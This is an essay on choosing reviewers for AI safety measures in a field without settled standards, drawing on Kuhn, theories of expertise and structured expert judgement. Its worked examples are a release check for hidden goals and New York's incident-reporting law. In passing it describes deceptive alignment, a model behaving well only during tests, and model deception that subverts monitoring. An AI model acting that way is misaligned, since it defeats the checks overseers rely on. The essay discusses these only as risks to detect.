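# Who counts as an expert on AI safety interventions when the field has no settled standards

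## Judging an AI safety measure before anyone knows whether it works

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. An *intervention* is any technical or governance measure proposed for that purpose, such as a test that a company runs on a new model, a change to how engineers train it, a licence, an audit, or a duty to report accidents.

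Interventions require money or legal authority, so a foundation or legislature will usually want advice before committing either. A *reviewer* is someone it asks to judge an intervention at that point. The reviewer judges whether the measure, as carried out by the people who would actually implement it, would reduce the harm it targets by enough to justify committing the money or authority. This doesn't require settling how dangerous AI is, and a reviewer who believes the danger is grave can still advise against the measure.

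Unlike a reviewer of a new drug, a reviewer of an AI safety intervention usually has no trial results to read, because the measure is new and the worst harms it targets have not happened yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls the resulting bind for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". According to Government Transformation's summary, *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, governments may expose citizens to harm if they act too slowly, and may design their measures badly if they act without robust technical understanding. Waiting is unlikely to bring clarity soon. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to an earlier edition of the international report, points out that safety standards for new technologies have often taken many decades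 to mature.

### Two proposals

Suppose a foundation receives a request for money to develop a check for hidden goals. Before a company releases a new model, a team would examine the model's internal computations for signs that it pursues aims its behaviour does not reveal. The team would draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour.

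The case for looking inside a model is that it might pass every behavioural test by behaving well only during the test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write that standard behavioural safety measures, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad conduct), are not robust to "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. They also write that it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. An earlier review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), says the methods need both conceptual and practical improvement before they can deliver many of their benefits. So the foundation's reviewer has a good reason to want such a check but no assurance that anyone can build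 it. A check that doesn't work might also do harm, since a company could release a model because it passed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

The other proposal is a rule that AI developers report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. New York State has enacted one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a short plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the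 company's internal use of the model.

What qualifies is a narrower matter than the word "incident" suggests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of event:

- death or injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training;
- death or injury that results from loss of control of a model;
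- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a category that starts at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the case of the deceptive model can be reported before anyone is harmed. The reporting duty covers every developer of a "frontier" model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, are also aimed at these large developers.

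A safety measure can become law long before there is evidence of whether it works. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. California has a comparable law that gives developers 15 days to report incidents, but it took effect only in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so there were at most three months of experience to draw on. New York's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2028, about two and a half years after the legislature's vote. It will contain only anonymised totals, and the individual reports are exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law. If the total is zero, outsiders will not be able to tell whether there were no incidents or none were reported.

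Enacting such a rule therefore doesn't settle whether it works, which matters to other legislatures that might copy it and to the New York office that may recommend changes to it. Like the check for hidden goals, the rule reduces harm only if several separate claims are all true.

### What Kuhn meant by a field without a paradigm

Missing results would matter less if experts agreed on what would count as a result. Many people in AI safety think experts do not agree on this, and so they call the field *pre-paradigmatic*.

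The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean a concrete scientific achievement, including its laws, applications and instruments, that a community accepts as the model for further work. Researchers who share a paradigm are committed to the same rules and standards, and they seldom disagree about fundamentals. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools divide it. In Kuhn's example, optics before Newton, one school held that light was particles coming off material bodies, another that it was a modification of the medium between the body and the eye, and another that it involved something the eye emitted. Because they had no common beliefs, each writer started again from the foundations and chose freely which experiments to explain. In their books, these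 writers responded to the other schools as much as they studied nature.

Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century followed the same pattern. Some experimenters took attraction and friction as the basic phenomena and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, and a third group started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid. Each group could explain the effects it started from but struggled with the rest. Benjamin Franklin's theory ended most of the quarrel because it did better than its competitors on problems that all the groups recognised, although it never quite accounted for the way two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

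A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members do not yet agree on the main problems, the methods or what counts as progress. Kuhn insisted that the early opticians were scientists even though their field was pre-paradigmatic, and that people in one can make significant discoveries. But such a field has no standard that outsiders, such as a funder or legislator looking for a reviewer, could use to tell good work from bad.

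### Whether the label fits AI safety

Dovetail's page *Pre-paradigmatic* applies that term to agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), which the group works on, and to AI alignment in general (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Researchers in these areas have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. Dovetail adds that they broadly agree on a cluster of problems, which is more than the early researchers of electricity had.

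The dispute is sharpest in interpretability. Daniel Tan's *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) raises doubts with a thought experiment from neuroscience, in which researchers study a microprocessor the way neuroscientists study brains, by knocking out parts and watching what changes. Engineers understand the chip completely, but this technique fails to uncover its structure. Interpretability researchers use similar techniques on networks that nobody understands, so they may lack the concepts to make sense of what they find.

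*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, whether their results are reproducible, and whether they predict anything. None met all three standards. Attention analysis, which infers how a model works from the parts of the input it weights most heavily, failed all of them. Probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect a piece of information in a network's activations, clearly passed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two. These are the raters' own verdicts, and another group might well score the methods differently, since the field has not settled its standards. Later in 2026, Barez and colleagues still described its scope and standards as evolving.

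Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, takes the opposite view in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the older study of how networks of simple units represent things). It took from them the idea that a network spreads a representation over many neurons, and the practice of testing a part's function by intervening on it.

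On this account, the field has even gone through small Kuhnian cycles. In the first wave, from about 2012, researchers looked for meaning in single neurons but found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the second, from 2022, they explained this by supposing that networks store more features than they have neurons, and they borrowed a mathematical technique to separate the features. That technique produced new anomalies and mixed results on practical tasks, and Sharkey thinks the field entered a "crisis" in 2025. Researchers who drop a method because experiments went against it are getting ordinary scientific feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the view that schools in the field talk past each other.

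Sharkey concedes that interpretability could well count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning rather than of neuroscience, since it has had to fight for a set of facts and practices that other machine-learning researchers accept. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that many members of the community share principles, problems and methods, although disputes over method continue. Part of its evidence is that the subject now has survey papers and a workshop at a major conference. Kuhn linked such institutions to a field's first paradigm, but he said the link weakened once they acquired a prestige of their own, so a workshop is weak evidence of a paradigm.

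Another objection is that Kuhn's scheme suits fields that aim at discovery, whereas AI safety aims at an outcome. People in the field largely agree on the end but are confused about the means, as the Apollo programme's engineers were at the outset. Kuhn gives this objection some support by setting medicine, technology and law apart as fields that exist to meet an external social need. But the Apollo comparison is limited because everyone could see when a rocket failed, whereas a check that misses a model's hidden goal produces the same clean report as a check on a model that has none.

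Feedback from present systems has a similar limit. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which is based on its author's intuitions rather than measurements, argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Researchers can measure the improvement, but they have no agreed way to determine how much would be enough.

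The label is more useful to a reviewer when applied to one question at a time than to the field as a whole. Rival researchers would accept the same experiment as a test of whether a probe finds a goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model, and whether it finds it again on a second run. They would not agree on an experiment to show whether a clean result on a new model means that the model has no hidden goal, which is the question the foundation is paying to have answered. The reporting rule has no firmer basis, since Kuhn thought it an open question which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all.

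### Where the border of the field runs

What one includes in AI safety also affects how settled the field looks and who counts as an expert in it. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field. The "Safety Conception" includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The "Catastrophic Conception" includes only or mainly work on catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the "Engineering Conception", the field is a branch of safety engineering and includes work that uses that discipline's methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

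Each definition of the field excludes different people. A specialist in algorithmic bias or online misinformation belongs to the field under the Safety Conception but is marginal under the Catastrophic one. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power fits the Catastrophic Conception but not the Engineering one, which also excludes people who design licensing regimes for large models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress that the choice of definition matters because a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers others view as experts and invite into political discussion. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, places AI safety within the wider practice of technological and systems safety, which would considerably increase the number of people who count as experts.

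Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception. They reason that a community built around it would rank projects only by how much they are expected to reduce harm, and would consult experts only to the extent that those experts know how to reduce it. They argue that any narrower rule must sometimes exclude a person or project that would have helped. They reply to the worry that catastrophic risks would then lose out by saying that work on those risks would still come first if it had the most merit.

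The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that someone can already tell who knows how to reduce harm and which projects have merit. Funders who could do that reliably would have little need for a border around the field. The paper does establish a reason not to treat membership of the field as proof of competence, or lack of membership as proof of incompetence.

It also identifies a premise that anyone reviewing the check for hidden goals has to consider, which is that today's models are enough like future ones for experimental findings to carry over. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to making researchers argue for that premise as a condition of entry to the field, since in practice only those already worried about catastrophe will bother. The requirement may be unfair as a rule for admitting research, but a foundation that wants the check to work on next year's model still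 needs a reviewer who can judge whether the premise is true.

A foundation or legislature can draw reviewers from four groups. Alignment and governance researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, or how companies and states should control them. Specialists from adjacent fields know a similar problem, such as accident reporting in aviation or the security of computer networks. Practitioners would carry out the intervention, such as the engineers who would run a check on a model before its release, or the company and government staff who would file and read incident reports. Forecasters regularly assign probabilities to future events and score their predictions against what happens.

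## What makes someone an expert, and the argument that this field has none

People in all four groups may present themselves as experts, but the word can mean that someone knows more than others about a subject, performs better than others at a task, or has a reputation for either. In a settled field, the same people tend to meet all three descriptions. In AI safety, a widely cited alignment theorist whose proposals nobody has ever tried has a reputation but hasn't been shown to perform better than others.

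### Knowledge, performance and reputation

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) defines an expert on a subject as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people. The expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs about the subject, since the majority may be badly wrong, and be able to use them to answer new questions correctly.

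Knowing more than most people is a low bar for expertise. *What do experts know* points out that not every undergraduate who has taken a chemistry course is a chemistry expert. The bar is even lower in a subject like interpretability, where someone who has read a few papers already knows more than nearly everyone.

Goldman also separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone who knows the evidence and the opinions thoroughly but is largely wrong on the primary questions is an expert only in a weak sense. The alignment theorist is at least a weak expert. Nobody can say whether the theorist is a strong one, because that depends on whether the untried proposals would work. According to *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*,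 weak expertise is expertise on a narrower subject, the literature of a field. A foundation could safely ask the theorist for roughly that, an account of what people have proposed and what others have said against it.

Performance is a stricter test. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise leads to superior, reproducible performance. The theorist has neither passed nor failed this test, because writing influential papers is a different task, and there is no performance at the relevant one to compare with anyone else's.

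That leaves reputation. Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if people widely believe them to be an expert, whether or not they are one. The theorist's citations are evidence of this kind of expertise. They would be evidence of more if the researchers who cite the theorist could find out who is right. Kahneman and Klein (2009) write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that psychologists who study professionals at work often identify experts by asking the professionals' colleagues, but also want evidence that the colleagues' consensus reflects objective success. Firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less under another captain have seen both captains fight fires, whereas the theorist's colleagues have seen only the theorist's papers.

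### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

If experts are defined as the people who turn out to be right, they can be identified only in hindsight, yet politicians have to choose their advisers before scientists agree. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) call this problem the "expert's regress" in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, and therefore base expertise on experience. They count people who have specialist skill but no certificate as experts. In AI safety, that would include an official who has handled incident reports for years.

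Evans and Collins mainly distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss the field competently with its members without being able to do its work. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on their later book, describes the interactional expert as someone who "may understand, but cannot do".

Interactional expertise takes more than a few briefings to acquire. According to an abstract on Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* page, people usually learn a field's language by working alongside its practitioners, and few social roles let someone learn it without contributing to the practice at all. A grant-maker who has spent years talking with interpretability researchers might have such a role, but a legislator who has heard two days of testimony does not.

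By this standard, the alignment theorist is a contributory expert in alignment theory, because the work of that field is producing arguments that other theorists build on. The theorist may also have interactional expertise in model training, if they talk to engineers often enough, but probably has neither kind in incident reporting. Contributory expertise doesn't depend on whether a field's work succeeds, so an accomplished astrologer would have it in astrology. A funder who has found a contributory expert still needs a reason to think the field's work produces right answers.

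### The sceptical argument

The theorist's difficulty seems to extend to everybody who judges AI safety interventions. A sceptic can put the argument like this:

1. An expert on a kind of question judges questions of that kind reliably.
2. People learn to judge reliably, and show others that they can, only through feedback on their earlier judgements.
3. Nobody has had feedback on whether an AI safety intervention prevents a catastrophe.
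4. Therefore, nobody is an expert on whether AI safety interventions prevent catastrophes.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The second premise has the most evidence, some of it from a collaboration between Klein and Kahneman. Klein had spent much of his career studying successful intuition, for example in fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent his on experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

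Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Kahneman had the opposite experience early on, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would do, and he still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, so a reviewer's conviction that a safety measure will work can't replace feedback.

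Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, a paper on why studies of experts had reached such different conclusions, adds that talent and learning are not sufficient for competence. Shanteau's theory gives competence five components. Four belong to the person: knowledge of the domain, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skill to make hard decisions, and good decision strategies. The fifth is a task with suitable characteristics. Shanteau's review, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it, found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, where they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and where the thing they judged stayed the same. Reviewing AI safety measures meets few of these conditions, because a reviewer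 has to judge what a measure will do to models that companies have not built yet.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and tested this by feeling the patient's tongue. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the examinations spread typhoid and made the predictions come true. A release check could produce false confirmation too, since even a worthless check appears to work as long as the models that pass it are harmless.

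### Testing the premises

The first premise is reasonable as a definition, but it sets a threshold that a funder may not need anyone to reach. A reviewer who is right somewhat more often than the alternatives is worth consulting, even if nobody would call that reviewer reliable. If the field has no experts, some reviewers could still be better than others, but the funder would be unsure which.

The second premise is too strong. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a reviewer can also reason explicitly. Anyone who reads New York's law, for example, can work out without any feedback that a small developer risks less by failing to report, because the civil penalties target large companies. People also don't always need feedback on the exact thing they are judging. Goldman mentions the scientists who worked out how to land a spaceship on the moon. Nobody had done it before, but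 they could draw on physics and engineering that others had tested many times.

But such reasoning is only as good as its assumptions, and many arguments about AI safety rest on assumptions about how future models will behave. The part of the second premise about *showing* others that one judges reliably is also harder to rebut. Even if a brilliant theorist could judge interventions well without feedback, outsiders couldn't distinguish them from an equally brilliant theorist who judges badly.

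The third premise is true of catastrophes, and would remain true for a long time even if every measure worked. But "this intervention prevents catastrophes" combines several claims, and the sceptic treats it as one, overlooking that a person may have had feedback on some parts and not others.

### Interventions as chains of claims

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, because they do well at some parts of their work and badly at others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm in the professions.

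It suggests breaking an intervention into a *claim chain* before looking for experts on it. A claim chain is the sequence of separate claims that must all hold for the intervention to reduce harm. For the check for hidden goals, the chain is roughly as follows.

| Question | What must be true | Does anyone get feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method detect what it should? | The team finds a hidden goal when a model has one, and rarely reports one when it has none. | Partly. Researchers can plant a goal in a model and see whether the team finds it. Nobody can yet score the team on goals that arise unplanned. |
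| Would developers adopt it? | Companies give the team access to a model's internals, and enough time before release. | Yes, within months of asking. |
| Could it be evaded? | Neither the model nor the way a company trains it defeats the check. | Partly. Researchers can try to build models that pass with a planted goal intact. A successful evasion in a real release could go unnoticed. |
| Would it change a release decision? | A company that gets a bad result delays, retrains or withholds the model. | Yes, but only when a bad result occurs, and mostly inside the company. |
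| Would harm fall? | Released models do less harm than they would have done without the check. | No, where the harm is a catastrophe. |

The chain for the 72-hour reporting rule has the same five questions. However, a report usually comes after a model's release, so the decision is more often whether to withdraw or repair the model.

| Question | What must be true | Does anyone get feedback? |
|---|---|---|
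| Does the rule detect what it should? | The legal definition covers the events that warn of serious harm, and developers notice those events. | Partly. After a public accident, officials can look for earlier events that should have led to a report. Events that nobody notices teach nothing. |
| Would developers adopt it? | Developers file reports, and do so on time. | Yes, for the state office that receives them. Outsiders will see only anonymised totals, from 2028. |
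| Could it be evaded? | Developers don't class incidents as something milder, or avoid finding out enough to start the clock. | Only when an unreported incident comes to light in some other way, for instance through a whistleblower. |
| Would it change a decision about a model? | A report leads the developer or the state to do something they would not otherwise have done. | Partly. Officials see what followed a report, but not what would have happened without it. |
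| Would harm fall? | Incidents become rarer or less severe because of the rule. | No for catastrophes. Slowly and ambiguously for smaller harms. |

So the sceptic's conclusion holds for the last claim in each chain and fails, to varying degrees, for the others. An interpretability researcher can learn from repeated trials which methods find planted goals. A person who has negotiated access to unreleased models knows what companies agree to and what they refuse. Someone who has run an accident-reporting scheme in aviation has had feedback on whether companies file honestly, which is relevant to the reporting rule. Collins and Evans would call this *referred expertise*, expertise gained in one field and applied to another, and its value here depends on how similar the aviation and AI industries are.

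Suppose, for illustration, that good reviewers judge each of the first four claims to be 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If nobody can say whether the fifth claim is 10% or 90% likely, the probability that the whole chain holds is between about 4% and 37%. The reviewers have lowered the upper limit considerably but barely changed the lower one.

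Expertise on the early claims is therefore more useful for rejecting proposals than for approving them. If companies will almost certainly refuse access, the foundation can reject the check without any view on catastrophes, whereas near-certain agreement would remove only one obstacle. Measures can also partly succeed, as when half the companies adopt a check, so a full assessment would estimate how much each step contributes as well as whether it holds.

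Whoever draws up the chain may leave out a claim, and assessing the claims separately can miss how they depend on one another. For example, companies may readily adopt a check because it never gives them a reason to delay a release. Separate experts on adoption and on release decisions could then each give an encouraging answer about a useless measure. To catch this, someone has to ask about release decisions at the companies that adopted the check, under the conditions on which they adopted it.

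Another risk, Kahneman and Klein warn, is that people with real skill at one task often carry their confidence over to other tasks, and that both they and their observers find it hard to see where the skill ends. Someone who is excellent at finding planted goals may speak just as confidently about how a company's executives would respond to a bad result.

### When only an expert can recognise an expert

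Even where expertise exists, a foundation or legislature has to find it, usually without having any itself. The philosopher Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, examines when this is possible. In some domains, anyone can judge the results. A mechanic's customer, for example, knows whether the car now starts. Other domains are "subtle", meaning that outsiders can't tell good results from bad. Particle physics is probably one, but outsiders can judge it indirectly, because nuclear engineers depend on it and anyone can see that reactors work. A *cognitive island* is a subtle domain with no such link to one whose results outsiders can judge. Only people who already have expertise in it can identify others who do. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples.

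Claims about AI safety interventions range from ones outsiders can easily check to ones they can hardly check at all. Organisers can plant hidden goals in some of a set of models and count how many a researcher finds, and a legislator can understand the score. No such score exists for the claim that an intervention would reduce catastrophic harm, and no neighbouring field supplies one. Alignment theory probably lies in between. Outsiders can't judge its arguments, but if a theory predicted which planted goals a method would miss, they could check that prediction against the test results. A theorist with untried proposals could then become easier to assess without anyone waiting for a catastrophe.

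Nguyen thinks experts can still be useful on a cognitive island. People with partial expertise can recognise someone who knows more, for instance an adviser whose new arguments repeatedly persuade them to revise their considered views. But they use their own judgement to decide whose arguments are good. If that judgement is badly wrong, they will pick advisers who are wrong in the same direction and take the agreement as confirmation. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber" and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. A foundation whose staff learned the subject from one school of alignment research could consult widely and carefully and still end up with that school's views.

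Trusting everyone equally doesn't solve this problem. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which agents listened to all sources without filtering them. This helped only when the agents' confidence tracked their correctness, and Kahneman and Klein give good reason to doubt that people's confidence does.

Legislatures face a further difficulty because they often want experts to settle a dispute. That requires what Nguyen calls a "public license", a way of identifying experts that all sides accept, whereas a foundation only needs to satisfy itself that a reviewer can be trusted. On a cognitive island, people with different starting views will choose or rank the experts differently, so no such licence is possible. Lawmakers who disagree about whether catastrophic risk is exaggerated could probably agree on who is good at finding planted goals, but they would be much less likely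 to agree on who understands catastrophe.

### Goldman's advice to the layperson

Goldman is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

A layperson usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but can watch how a debate goes. If one side answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first side has more expertise. Goldman warns that quick and polished replies may come from practice at debating. In AI safety, a claim about future models can also go unrefuted in a debate because nobody can test it.

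Counting heads works only if the experts have some independence from one another. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift one's belief. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The odds on H should then change by this factor:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)
× P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

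If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second line equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose a layperson starts at even odds, and X is twice as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false. Learning that X believes H raises the layperson's probability for H to 67%. Agreement from an equally good and independent Y would raise it to 80%, but ten people repeating X would leave it at 67%.

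Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that deciding by how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Goldman's practical warning still applies even if Coady is right. Goldman notes that people in the same intellectual field very often share an influence, and this must be a concern when reviewers of a safety measure have learned the subject from the same few writers.

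Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman explains that they rest on agreement, because the people who award them check that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. In a pre-paradigmatic field, rival schools disagree about which methods and facts are fundamental, so a credential may show only which school approves of its holder.

Bias is often easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A funder should ask who pays a reviewer, but the answer may not help it choose between candidates, because the people who know most about release decisions work for the companies that make them, and the people who know most about detecting hidden goals may need grants to continue their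 work. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is even harder for outsiders to detect, and gives the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that laypeople will reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing the experts instead of the issue. Goldman's best answer is the track record, a person's past judgements scored against what happened. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but when the day comes anyone can see whether the prediction was right. Someone who is repeatedly right must know things that others don't, and can then vouch for other experts whom the layperson cannot test.

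A funder can use this method today for the early claims in each chain. It can ask an interpretability researcher for past predictions about which techniques would find planted goals, and compare them with the results. No reviewer has a comparable record on whether catastrophic harm would fall, so for that claim the funder needs a substitute, such as a score on related questions whose answers the organisers already know.

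## Testing a reviewer's judgement without a track record on the problem

Funders who cannot score a reviewer's past judgements usually rely on experience, publications and colleagues' opinions instead. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride et al., 2011) tested how well colleagues' opinions predict accuracy. The study ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as epidemiology, animal health and ecology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and one another to do on test questions about the workshop's subject. They then estimated five to ten quantities that the organisers could check, discussed the estimates, and answered again in private.

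The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings correlated with colleagues' ratings at between 0.68 and 0.94, and in every workshop people with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. The correlations between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people made smaller errors.

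No workshop had more than 25 people, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected, and nine of the twelve correlations were in the expected direction. How well regarded someone is probably predicts their performance slightly. It is still a poor way to pick one reviewer, because in five of the six workshops the average of everyone's second answers did about as well as the best-regarded participant, or better.

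Burgman and colleagues draw the same conclusion about qualifications and experience, but they report correlations with accuracy only for colleagues' ratings. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* fills part of that gap. Among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, academic title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to performance. Those who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

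If standing is such a weak guide to reviewers' judgement, organisers have to test them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risks, which is a reason to test AI safety reviewers too.

### Seed questions and the classical model

A *seed question* is one that organisers use to score a reviewer's judgement, and whose answer they know or soon will. The best-known method that uses seed questions is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Panels have since used it on nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

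A reviewer answers each seed question with three numbers: a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the reviewer judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall in those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The *calibration score* measures how far the results depart from this pattern. With M questions, let s be the share of true answers that landed in an interval and p the share that should have. Then add up over the four intervals:

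D = 2M × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a reviewer with accurate percentiles would get a D at least this large by chance, which organisers calculate from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the truth falls in the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times over ten questions, D is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.89), or about 0.9, and the calibration score is 0.83. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the reviewer's ranges have missed the truth six times out of ten, so D is about 15 and the score is 0.002.

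A reviewer could do well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be of any use. The *information score* counters this by comparing the answer with a flat distribution over the whole range of plausible values. If r is the share of that range that an interval covers, then for each question:

I = Σ p ln(p ÷ r)

Suppose the question asks for a percentage. A reviewer who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55. Organisers average this score over the questions and multiply it by the calibration score. They set the product to zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and each reviewer's weight is their share of the total. With a cutoff of 0.05, three reviewers might come out like this:

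| Reviewer | Where ten true answers landed | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0 | 0% |

Reviewer C is as precise as Reviewer B but is wrong too often to be given any weight. The organisers then use these weights to combine the reviewers' answers to the real questions.

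Most of the evidence for the method comes from its inventor, Roger Cooke. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To test performance weights on fresh questions, Cooke and his colleagues calculated them from 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

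Performance weights scored higher on the classical model's own measure, which multiplies calibration by information, because they gave narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on average, 0.54 against 0.43. An earlier analysis by Colson and Cooke, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found performance weights ahead in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. It also found that the weights did less well on new questions.

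Some statisticians doubt that good performance is a lasting trait, since an expert may just have been lucky or less tired that day. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study. If the differences between experts were noise, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that noise could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

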